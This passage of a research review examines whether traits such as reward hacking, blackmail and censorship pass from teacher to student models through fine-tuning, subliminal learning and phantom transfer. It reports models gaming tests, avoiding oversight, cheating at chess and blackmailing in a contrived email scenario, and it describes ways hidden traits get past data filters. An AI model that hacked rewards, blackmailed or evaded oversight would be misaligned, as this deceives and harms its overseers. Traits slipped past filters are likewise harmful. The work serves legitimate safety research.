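In the second row, the model avoided oversight much more often after training, even though it had never seen an example of this. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini also hacked more on serious-harm tasks after the mixed training. But when its training scenarios had no oversight, its hacking rate on tasks with oversight barely changed.

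The demonstrations contained only the final commands, without reasoning, so a model can learn to cheat in new situations without reading any argument for it. This supports the content explanation, although this content is unusually easy to generalize. All the scenarios have the same structure, and every prompt explains the scoring in detail, which may encourage the model to act as a reward-seeking agent. Human reviewers found that 22 of 25 hackable scenarios worked as intended, an error rate too low to explain the increases.

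The main comparison is with GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from greater skill rather than a greater willingness to cheat. The demonstrations taught the model to work out which commands earn the most reward, which would help it complete hacks it might previously have tried without success. A comparison with a student trained only on scenarios where honesty earned the most reward would help to separate the two explanations.

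None of these purpose-made demonstrations came from an RL run. Khalifa and colleagues make this point about *School of Reward Hacks*, noting that most of its examples are deliberately curated hacks, whereas o4-mini produced the hacks in their own data (1.2% of examples) without being prompted to. Purpose-made datasets show that SFT on cheating can be enough to spread it, but not whether the trajectories from an actual RL run contain enough cheating of the right kind to do so.

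### Honest answers that still teach cheating

Removing the hacks worked in Countdown-Code, but it can fail if the remaining trajectories contain reasoning about hacking. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model trained only on honest solutions cheated more afterwards.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. To pass every test, a solution had to treat the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using a language-model judge and a manual check, which left 146 examples.

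They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples. When they kept the system prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked less after training. When they removed that encouragement from the training prompt, it hacked more on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had trained on was honest.

The researchers think the reasoning was responsible. About half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one case, the model noticed that a test had the wrong value for the minimum of three numbers. It considered adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations", then wrote the correct function anyway. Such reasoning is a response to an instruction in the original prompt, so a student trained without that prompt learns to produce it unprompted and may act on it when solving new problems.

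Most of the examples were less suspicious than this, and seven of ten that the researchers picked at random looked innocent, so the model's outputs may have carried the tendency in some less visible way. To check, the researchers fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same examples. After training without the encouragement in the prompt, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. Still, every model hacked more after training without the encouragement than after training with it. The researchers conclude that the effect does not depend entirely on the student being the same model that wrote the text, although it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

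The fall in the GPT-4.1 models suggests that the examples have two opposing effects. They teach a model to think about hacking, but also to give an honest answer in the end. One reader of the post suggested that a model that seldom thinks about hacking is affected mostly by the reasoning, while one that already hacks a lot learns more from the honest endings. If so, the same filtered dataset could make one model worse and another better.

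The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning caused the effect, though they agreed with readers that this would be valuable. They confirmed the effect only on these programming problems and a multiple-choice version of them. They also say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models reward hack today.

EleutherAI found that fine-tuning a model on hacked answers alone changed how it reasoned. Its researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits with the reasoning left out, then let it reason about the same problems. The model still produced working exploits in about 34% of cases, usually after reasoning that showed an intention to exploit the check.

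Looking for suspicious reasoning is not a reliable way to find hacks either. In EleutherAI's other model, which the researchers tracked through training, the reasoning for 62.5% of the hacks at one early checkpoint contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, when hacking was more common, the figure was only 16.7%. Early hacks often looked accidental, so a filter that searches for these words would miss many of them. Filtering only by outcome would also leave in the honest answers with suspicious reasoning.

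The Countdown-Code result is compatible with the perfect-labels experiment. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, so its honest trajectories may have contained few thoughts about rewriting the test, and the summaries may have left out some of these thoughts. A teacher that RL has trained to hack on most problems is more like GPT-4o-mini with the hack-encouraging prompt. Its inclination to hack comes from its weights instead of a prompt, but can still show up in the reasoning before an honest answer, and the student starts without that inclination.

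This affects a control that the three-model test needs, a second student trained on honest answers to the same prompts. If researchers take those answers from the hacking teacher's honest attempts, the control student may learn to think about hacking too. Both students could then hack, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the hacks in the data made no difference. The honest answers should come from a model that never learned to hack, such as the RL teacher trained with the flaw fixed.

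## Experiments that change the teacher and keep the prompts

Deleting a teacher's bad trajectories removes the prompts along with the answers, so researchers can't tell which mattered. The alternative is to keep every prompt and have a different model answer it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in June 2026, in its study of why SFT filters fail to remove unwanted behaviour.

The team chose three traits that Gemini shows after SFT alone but Olmo 3, the comparison model, does not. The first is blackmail, tested in a scenario where the model handles a company's email, reads about an executive's affair and could use it as leverage. The team calls this scenario highly contrived. The second is doubt about the date. The model summarizes documents dated 2026, and a judge model counts how often it questions whether the year is 2026. The third is negative emotion. The team repeatedly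 tells the model that it is wrong, and the judge rates the intensity of its emotional language from 0 to 10.

### Four sets of answers

The researchers took 10,000 random prompts from the data that the Allen Institute for AI used for Olmo 3's SFT. The prompts already had answers from two reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 each answer every prompt once, and fine-tuned the pretraining-only version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each of the four sets of answers. The students started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts, so any differences between them must come from the answers or from chance.

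| Trait | Student of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Student of the original Olmo answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Kept it | Lost it |
| Doubt about the date | Kept it | Lost it |
| Negative emotion | Lower than after Gemini's own SFT | Also lower, with little difference between teachers |

The students of Kimi and GLM fit the same pattern. On blackmail and date doubt, a teacher with a higher score generally produced a student with a higher score. However, the students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. One possible reason for the additional blackmail is that a finished model has been trained to hold back in such scenarios, but its answers to ordinary prompts don't pass that restraint on to the student. The same thing could explain a student that behaves worse than its teacher in the three-model test.

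The student trained on the Olmo answers is the most relevant to the question about RL. Those answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which both learned to reason through RL, yet the student did not blackmail or doubt the date as the Gemini-taught student did. Imitating RL-trained reasoners was therefore not enough to produce these traits. However, the team did not run the three tests on QwQ-32B or R1, so the student may lack the traits because those models lack them too.

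A student can also avoid blackmail because it never notices the opportunity. To check this, the researchers had a judge read each model's reasoning. The student trained on the Olmo answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, but was also the least likely to use it once it had noticed. Olmo 3 itself almost never noticed, so its clean record is weak evidence of what a more capable Olmo would do.

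Negative emotion had a different source. It fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual SFT prompts with Olmo's, while the choice of teacher made no significant difference. The team suspects that Gemini's prompts don't settle how the model reacts to repeated criticism, or draw out frustrated answers that the student then learns. The base model seems to matter too, because Olmo's base scored significantly lower than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data. If the team had studied only this trait, it might have concluded that teachers hardly matter.

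### Swapping answers and deleting prompts

To find which answers carried a trait, the researchers mixed the Gemini and Olmo answers, starting with random mixtures. Doubt about the date rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers.

They then chose prompts by a feature of the answers. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, for example, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's involved role-play. The team did four training runs for most such groups. The results for role-play were as follows.

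| Answers to the 540 role-play prompts | Answers to the other 9,460 | Blackmail after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Prompts deleted | Olmo | Almost as with Olmo answers throughout |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| Prompts deleted | Gemini | Almost as with Gemini answers throughout |

Replacing a little over 5% of the answers changed whether the model blackmailed. Using Gemini's role-play answers in a dataset otherwise written by Olmo was enough to make the model blackmail, and replacing those answers in a dataset otherwise written by Gemini stopped it. But deleting the same 540 prompts from the Gemini data changed almost nothing. The researchers found the same pattern for date doubt when they took the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and either swapped the answers or deleted the prompts.

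Replacing answers has a different effect from deleting them because the student learns from the replacements how to behave when a prompt offers it a role to play. After deletion, it has no such examples and generalises from the remaining 9,460 Gemini answers. The team describes this as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it readily takes on roles, and the scenario gives it one. If so, the answers that cause blackmail need not contain any, and a filter for threats or coercion could miss all of them. Other small groups of answers also affected blackmail. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety-related prompts, increased it when all the other answers came from Olmo, although they made up less than 1% of the data. For date doubt, only the prompts that mentioned dates had a larger effect than their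 share of the data would predict.

Filtering is likely to have the same problem as a test of the content explanation. If researchers delete all visible hacks from an RL-trained teacher's trajectories and the student still cheats, that doesn't show that the hacks had no effect or that the student picked up the tendency in some hidden way. In the role-play experiment, the answers mattered a great deal, but deletion failed to reveal it.

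Replacing answers also keeps the mix of prompts fixed, and it lets researchers change half the dataset or more without leaving the student so few examples that it overfits. Replacing a set of answers changes the training data more than deleting the same number of examples, so the effect is easier to detect. The team compares the method to activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another to see which ones change the output.

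However, swapping the teacher changes the wording and style of the training answers as well as the behaviour they show. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) separates these effects by keeping the content of the answers matched and changing only who wrote them. Answers in the teacher's words gave the student stronger concern for animal welfare and stronger self-preservation than versions the student had rewritten itself. The student's own versions preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Part of what a teacher passes on therefore depends on how it writes. Unfamiliar wording alone is unlikely to explain the blackmail results, though, since a teacher related to Gemini passed the trait on.

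### Rival explanations for failed filters

The team first listed reasons a trait might survive filtering. Its experiments narrow the list for blackmail and date doubt, but most of the reasons remain possible for negative emotion.

| Explanation | Evidence on blackmail and date doubt |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Contradicted: the Olmo answers removed it |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened: with the prompts fixed, the answers made the difference |
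| Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Weakened for the same reason |
| Subliminal learning between models with the same initial weights | Weakened: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different initial weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions weakened: the three traits behaved differently |
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter | Still possible |
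| The student infers what kind of assistant wrote the data, and that kind has the trait | Still possible |

The argument against subliminal learning assumes that it requires shared initial weights. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between model families and survived paraphrasing of the whole dataset. Different initial weights therefore make one mechanism less likely, but they don't rule out every hidden way for traits to pass from teacher to student.

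The last two explanations in the table are hard to separate. If mild examples cause the effect, a strict enough filter should remove it. If the student instead infers a whole character from its data, almost any large sample of the teacher's answers will produce the effect, and deleting a few will not help. The team reads the smooth effect of random mixtures as weak evidence for the second explanation. But mild examples scattered evenly through the data would also produce a smooth effect, because their number would grow in proportion to the number of Gemini answers.

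### An open replication

Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini experiment because they don't have the base model or its SFT data. In July 2026, Arthur Conmy published a version that uses models anyone can download, along with his code and the resulting weights. In June, Conmy's website described him as a research engineer at Google DeepMind, but he did this work independently of any employer. He also discussed it with Joshua Engels, who worked on the original study, so the people involved were less independent of that study than the models and data were.

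Conmy took 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo 3 distribution, had a teacher answer them, and fine-tuned a student from a different model family. He used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. One experiment cost about $3 for the teacher's answers and $30 for the training.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every episode. The main student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already been through chat training. Conmy ran three training seeds with 150 episodes each.

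| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 4.7% (7 of 150) |
| Trained on Gemma's answers | 25.8% (116 of 450) |
| Same, with the role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Same, with the role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Rates for individual seeds ranged from 21% to 31%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The pattern of swapping and deleting closely matches the Gemini study. Only 844 prompts (4.2%) involved role-play, but replacing the answers to them reversed about four-fifths of the increase. The resulting blackmail rate of 8.7% is still roughly four times that of Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the new answers and blackmailed in 3 of 150 episodes.

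Some of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data also erodes safety training, though less than harmful data does, so it compares every model with a common fine-tuned baseline. Conmy's run with rewritten role-play also partly controls for this. That student had about as much fine-tuning as the others, and over 95% of its training text still came from Gemma, yet it blackmailed far less. General damage from fine-tuning can therefore account for only a small part of the effect.

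A second student, the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, blackmailed in 0–1% of episodes after training on Gemma's answers, with 90 episodes per condition. Conmy found little support for the explanation that a base model lacks the skill to use the email tool and follow the plot, because both students called the tool inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario. In one episode, the Qwen student read the emails about the affair, set them aside as personal and sent a warning about strategy. A third student, Llama 3.2 3B, also showed almost no blackmail, but nearly half of its answers in the final version of the test broke down into gibberish or stray formatting symbols.

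Conmy's Nemotron result shows that the teacher's answers to the same set of prompts used with Qwen could pass on the tendency. If he had used only Qwen, his result would have looked like evidence that ordinary answers don't pass it on.

### Traits in answers on other subjects

Conmy's second trait was political censorship. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Qwen3.5-9B often refuses or repeats the claims of Chinese state media. Conmy trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 ordinary prompts, then asked 90 questions about events that the Chinese government censors. A judge measured what share of the documented facts each model actively denied.

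The untrained Llama model denied about 1% of the facts. The student denied about 35%, even after another model had filtered out the training answers it flagged as sensitive to China, which were only 4 of the 20,000. Conmy attributes the denial to Qwen's ordinary answers, but adds that early follow-up work by other researchers may trace it to more general political content.

Comparing the student with the untrained base model may somewhat overstate the censored teacher's effect. A model that only continues text may deny few facts because it seldom answers questions directly, and a small model that has just learned to answer confidently may get history wrong even if its teacher isn't censored. Training a second Llama student on an uncensored teacher's answers to the same 20,000 prompts would show how much of the 35% comes from Qwen.

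Conmy also wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. When Qwen answered them, the student's denial rate rose to 48%, close to Qwen's own rate of about 44%. When Gemma 3 27B, a more honest teacher on these subjects, answered them instead, the student's rate fell to about 5%.

This last result also shows that a successful swap does not prove the replaced answers caused the trait. The 660 prompts were not in the original data, so they could not have caused the original denial, yet honest answers to them removed most of it. Good answers can override a tendency that the student picked up elsewhere. To show that particular answers cause a trait, researchers also need the reverse run, which adds those answers to otherwise harmless data. In the Gemini study's reverse run, adding Gemini's role-play answers to Olmo's data produced blackmail in the student. For reward hacking,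 researchers would need to insert an RL-trained model's hacks into an honest teacher's data, as well as replace them in the RL-trained model's own data.

### Where the two studies disagree

For the third trait, negative emotion, Conmy's result differs from the Gemini team's original result. He trained the Qwen3.5-9B base model on answers from Gemma 3 27B, which is unusually prone to expressing despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The student used more negative language than a control student trained on Llama 3.1 70B's answers, so in his experiment the trait depended on the teacher. The Gemini team had used prompts from the same source and found no significant effect of the teacher.

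Gemma may be a more extreme teacher than those in the Gemini study. The inherited effect was also mild. After Conmy removed the 1,011 answers that a judge had scored at least 1 out of 10 for negative emotion, the student's average score was 0.68 out of 10, mostly from scores of 1 or 2. A stricter filter that combined three passes of the judge removed 1,988 answers, but the average only fell to 0.63, within the variation between seeds. Nearly all the additional answers it caught were borderline, as one would expect if the trait comes from text that no judge would flag.

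Conmy used this student to test whether a model inherits a trait because it concludes that it is the teacher. He removed every answer containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and trained a new student on the rest. The new student did not identify itself as Gemma, but its language was just as negative. This is better evidence against that explanation than the Gemini study provided, at least for this trait and this pair of models.

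He could not replicate the date result. None of the Gemma and Gemini models he tried, including Gemini 3 Flash, doubted the date in any of 64 attempts. A model that doubts the date 5% of the time would have about a 4% chance of never doing so in 64 attempts, so he could have missed a low rate. He left the trait out because he couldn't tell whether it was absent or his test was too weak. He presents the project as a starting point for others to build on, and puts that ahead of making the findings as clear as possible.

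### A null result from a vendor

Another test of censorship found no transfer. CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models to financial firms, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to solve finance problems. The company's founder posted the results as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one about another country. One pair, for example, covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two questions differed by about 45 points. CTGT reports that every student stayed within a point of the model it started from.

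The result is weak evidence about imitation in general. The training data was all about finance and contained nothing sensitive to China. It consisted of only 176 on-policy examples, according to a passage a reader quotes from the company's write-up. The method was a form of on-policy distillation, in which the student wrote its own reasoning and trained on short corrected stretches of it. The student therefore had much less of the teacher's text to learn from than Conmy's Llama did. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the work covers only one pair of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

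CTGT also has a commercial interest in reassuring firms about distilled models, although it says the ones it sells don't use Chinese models. It has released its questions and scoring code, so others can check the evaluation. The finding is plausible for a small, narrow dataset and a student from another family. It doesn't contradict Conmy's result, because the two experiments differ in the range of prompts, the amount of data, the training method and the student.

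### The teacher before RL

None of these experiments shows where a teacher got its trait. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 had both been through pretraining, SFT and further training before they wrote answers for their students. When a student learns blackmail from those answers, this shows that their content is enough to transfer the behavior, but the teacher could have acquired it at any stage of its training.

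Google DeepMind's preceding post traced most of Gemini's safety properties to pretraining and SFT, but it leaves the same gap, because RL-trained models may have written some of the SFT data. The team remarks that once a teacher has a behaviour, for example through RL, passing it on to later models is easier. The post's experiments are consistent with this possibility but don't test it.

Changing the teacher could test whether RL causes misalignment if the two teachers were the same model just before and just after RL. Both would answer the same prompts, and researchers would fine-tune identical students, one on each teacher's answers.

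- If both students blackmail at the same rate, RL did not add the tendency, at least not in a form that these answers carry.
- If only the student of the later version does, RL introduced something into the answers and imitation was enough to pass it on. RL would then be the origin of the trait, while the student's behaviour would still support the content explanation.
- If neither student blackmails but the later teacher does, the pressure explanation remains possible, along with all the ordinary reasons why a trait fails to transfer.

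Tang and Yen's experiments on willingness to risk harm are a partial template for this, because they included a student of the unmodified teacher. When they repeated the on-policy distillation with three seeds, the earlier pattern held, and only the harm-accepting teacher shifted its Qwen student consistently. In all nine runs with Granite students, accuracy on held-out questions was lower after training than before, but the harm-accepting teacher still shifted its student's attitude to risk. A student that has learned none of its teacher's skills may therefore still have acquired its dispositions.

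The Olmo 7B checkpoints from Golechha and colleagues would make good teachers for such an experiment. The earlier teacher should be the checkpoint from after fine-tuning on invented documents about hacking but before RL, so that it differs from the later teacher only by RL. Researchers could then swap the two teachers' answers on chosen groups of prompts, starting with those where the later teacher hacks. This could show which of the answers that changed during RL a student must be trained on to behave like the later teacher.

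## Traits passed on through data that does not show them

Swapping a teacher's answers shows whether they carry a trait, but not whether a reader could detect it. Since 2025, researchers have passed traits from one model to another through text that shows no sign of them. The three-model test is especially vulnerable to this hidden transfer because its student starts from the same weights as its teacher.

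### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that matched a strict format, so the data contained nothing but numbers. They then fine-tuned the original model on this data, without the instruction about owls, and it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They call this effect subliminal learning. It also occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the training data was code or reasoning for mathematics problems instead of numbers.

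*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that with GPT-4.1, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The student gave harmful answers even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another version, the teacher wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers whose reasoning a judge considered aligned. The student again became misaligned, while students of several aligned teachers did not. *Subliminal Learning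 as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, in which a prompt made the teacher misaligned. After the student trained on the teacher's number sequences, 29.55% of its valid answers were misaligned.

A trait could pass through filtered data because the filter missed traces of it. Cloud and colleagues looked for such traces with language-model classifiers and by hand, and found none that reliably revealed the trait. Their comparison between models is stronger evidence against this explanation. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the numbers had some ordinary association with owls, Qwen should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

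### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about this. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has moved a small distance to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $D(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on input $x$ with respect to its weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs on $x$ now differ from the starting model's by $D(x)\Delta$. The student takes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce half the average squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This step is

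$$\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x[D(x)^\top D(x)]\,\Delta$$

and multiplying it by the teacher's step gives

$$\Delta^\top\delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\|D(x)\Delta\|^2\geq 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so to first order the student cannot move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no first-order effect on any of the training outputs.

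The same reasoning applies to the teacher's training loss. If the teacher took a gradient step to lower some loss $L_T$, then $\Delta=-c\,\nabla L_T$ for some positive $c$, and the student's step changes that loss by about $-\Delta^\top\delta/c$, which is zero or less. For a teacher trained by RL, $L_T$ is minus the RL objective. Imitating this teacher's number sequences would therefore move the student, if at all, towards higher reward in an environment it had never seen.

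Fine-tuning on sampled text gives the same result on average, and filtering the text does not remove the effect. Let $s(y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_0(y)$, where $y$ is an output for a given prompt. Suppose a filter keeps some outputs and discards others, and a control student trains on the starting model's own outputs after the same filter. The filter pushes both students in a common direction. The difference between their steps satisfies

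$$\Delta^\top(\delta-\delta_{control})\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Var}[\Delta^\top s(y)]\geq 0$$

where the variance is over the starting model's outputs that pass the filter. It is zero only if the teacher's change raised or lowered the probability of all the surviving outputs in the same proportion. Deleting every visible hack would rarely achieve that.

These results assume identical starting weights, a small change in the teacher, and a single small step of plain gradient descent by the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem guarantees nothing about later steps. A teacher that has moved further from the starting weights gives a stronger signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of the change. R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps, so the theorem is little help in predicting how closely a student would follow it. The theorem also doesn't establish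 how far the student moves, so a student could move slightly towards its teacher and show no change in behaviour.

The effect can still be large in practice, at least in small networks. Cloud and colleagues trained an image classifier to imitate a teacher network that recognized handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits even though its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

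### A direction in the model's activations

The theorem doesn't explain how a list of numbers can pass on a liking for owls in particular. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changed the teacher's activations on average. When they added that average change to the activations of a model without the instruction, the model produced data that passed on the trait. When they kept the instruction but removed the change, students acquired almost none of the trait.

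Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. Resetting its activations along that direction to their original values removed over half of the trait-related behaviour. The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the better an animal's vector worked when added directly to the model, the more of the preference for that animal a student acquired. Preferences for four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer.

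A steering vector for liking cats makes a model talk about cats, and it also slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens in ways that depend on the model's particular weights. A filter can remove the mentions of cats, but a student with the same weights can still reduce its loss on the unrelated tokens by learning the vector, and so it learns to like cats. A model with different weights represents cats differently, so training on the same tokens doesn't give it that preference.

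Liu and colleagues studied how such small differences add up. They scored each number sequence by how much more probable it was with the trait-inducing prompt than with neutral ones. The average score is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the teacher's outputs, even though a single sequence can score negative. The score barely predicted the effect of training on one sequence, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they grouped sequences by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the score's correlation with movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of this increase is expected, because averaging over groups raises a correlation by itself. Still, the result suggests why inspecting samples one at a time finds nothing.

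*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, an ICML 2026 paper, partly contradicts this. The researchers added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which increased transfer by a factor of 2.7 in Gemma and 1.8 in Llama. They conclude that structure in the weights with no meaning of its own plays a crucial role, which fits the theorem. But they found that students came to imitate a steering vector only when their teachers were steered, not when their teachers were prompted. Blank and colleagues did find such a vector in students of prompted teachers, so the mechanism remains unsettled for prompted teachers, the most common kind.

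Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. In three language models, Blank and colleagues saw it only when they combined low-rank training, such as LoRA, with an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Training all the weights did not pass on the preference, and neither did plain gradient descent, even though the theorem covers it. A few weights with very large gradients seem to overwhelm the signal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between another group, which calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, and Blank and colleagues, who treat low-rank training as part of the mechanism.

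### From owls to hacking

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a tendency to cheat. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer ordinary requests unrelated to spelling. Training a student on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for its teacher. No system prompt they tried raised the original model above 29.8%. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%, but unlike the student, it failed completely on counts above the range in the training data. A single vector therefore doesn't seem to explain everything that transfers.

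Another teacher answered in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time after a woman's name and never after a man's. They had partly learned the conditional behavior, even though it never appeared in their data. This is relevant to reward hacking because a model that hacks usually does so only under certain conditions.

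The last experiment comes closest to the three-model test. Qwen3.6-27B played chess against a strong program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Dubiński and colleagues searched for a steering vector that made the model cheat, then trained student models on 100,000 number sequences from the steered model.

| Model | Episodes with hacking |
|---|---|
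| Steered teacher | Nearly all |
| Students of the steered teacher | 58.3% (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%) |
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers | At most 7.3% |

The controls show that training on numbers did not simply damage the model until it cheated. But these students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than sampled text. The backdoor also transferred through sampled text, though this required 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. When fine-tuning on ordinary trajectories, each example should therefore carry a weaker hidden signal.

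A trait can also persist without showing in a model's answers. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer owls and passed the preference through ten generations, each trained on numbers generated by the previous one. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% in the first teachers to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test prompt.

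### Phantom transfer

A student from another model family may not be a clean control. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the idea that hidden signals pass only between models with the same starting weights. They told Gemma 3 12B to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests as briefly as possible. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target, then had GPT-5.1-mini rate the rest three times and discarded any with a rating above zero.

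Student models from families other than the teacher's still acquired the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite leader, religion or place, after the data had been treated further. Models trained on answers from a teacher that lacked the instruction named the target close to 0% of the time.

| Further treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
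|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% removed at random | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| Filtered by a judge that knew the target and method | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| Every answer paraphrased by another model | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |

Neither the judge nor paraphrasing stopped the transfer. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. That is fair for the judge but less so for paraphrasing, which removed about three-quarters of the effect for Stalin.

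Readers of the first post about this work, *subliminal learning across models*, doubted that the data was free of the target. The post says the method "isn't strictly subliminal", because answers to open-ended questions keep some associations with the target. The phrase "forging ahead" appeared often in the Stalin data, and answers in the New York data often recommended public transport. One reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 the post with the targets blacked out, along with 1,000 samples from each dataset, and it identified three of the five targets. When the researchers gave it those three datasets without explaining the method, it identified only one. Another reader proposed calling the effect "subtle generalization" and keeping "subliminal learning" for transfer that fails between unrelated models.

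*Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* acknowledges that some references remained in the data, but argues that they can't be the whole explanation, because stricter filtering and paraphrasing both failed to stop the transfer. The researchers don't know what carries the preference. Their best guess is that models learn common associations between wording and subject during pretraining. Data from open-ended prompts, which leave a teacher more room for such wording, passed on the preference much more strongly than data from narrower ones. If the guess is right, a good enough reader could in principle find the signal, which may not be true of the owl numbers.

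### What counts as content

For the three-model test, these results divide the content of a trajectory into visible and hidden. Visible content is anything a careful reader could point to, such as a command that overwrites a test or a remark about time constraints. Hidden content is a pattern of token choices that readers cannot detect and that changes only models with the same starting weights. Phantom transfer falls between the two, because readers cannot detect the signal but it still affects unrelated models.

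If a student model inherits hacking through the visible content of the trajectories, that supports the content explanation. If it inherits hacking through hidden content, the trajectories have worked as a partial copy of the teacher's weights, and the result doesn't show whether examples of hacking teach a model to hack. Editing the bad trajectories would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

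Using the same base model for teacher and student gives the cleanest comparison, but it also provides the shared weights required for traits to pass through data that does not show them. Training a second student from another model family on the same trajectories helps to separate this hidden transfer from the effects of the trajectories' visible content.

| Same-base student | Student from another family | Possible reading |
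|---|---|---|
| Hacks | Hacks | Visible content, or associations that both families share |
| Hacks | Does not hack | Hidden content, or a second family that resists hacking |
| Does not hack | Hacks | A second family that is more prone to hacking |
| Does not hack | Does not hack | RL pressure, or any ordinary failure to transfer |

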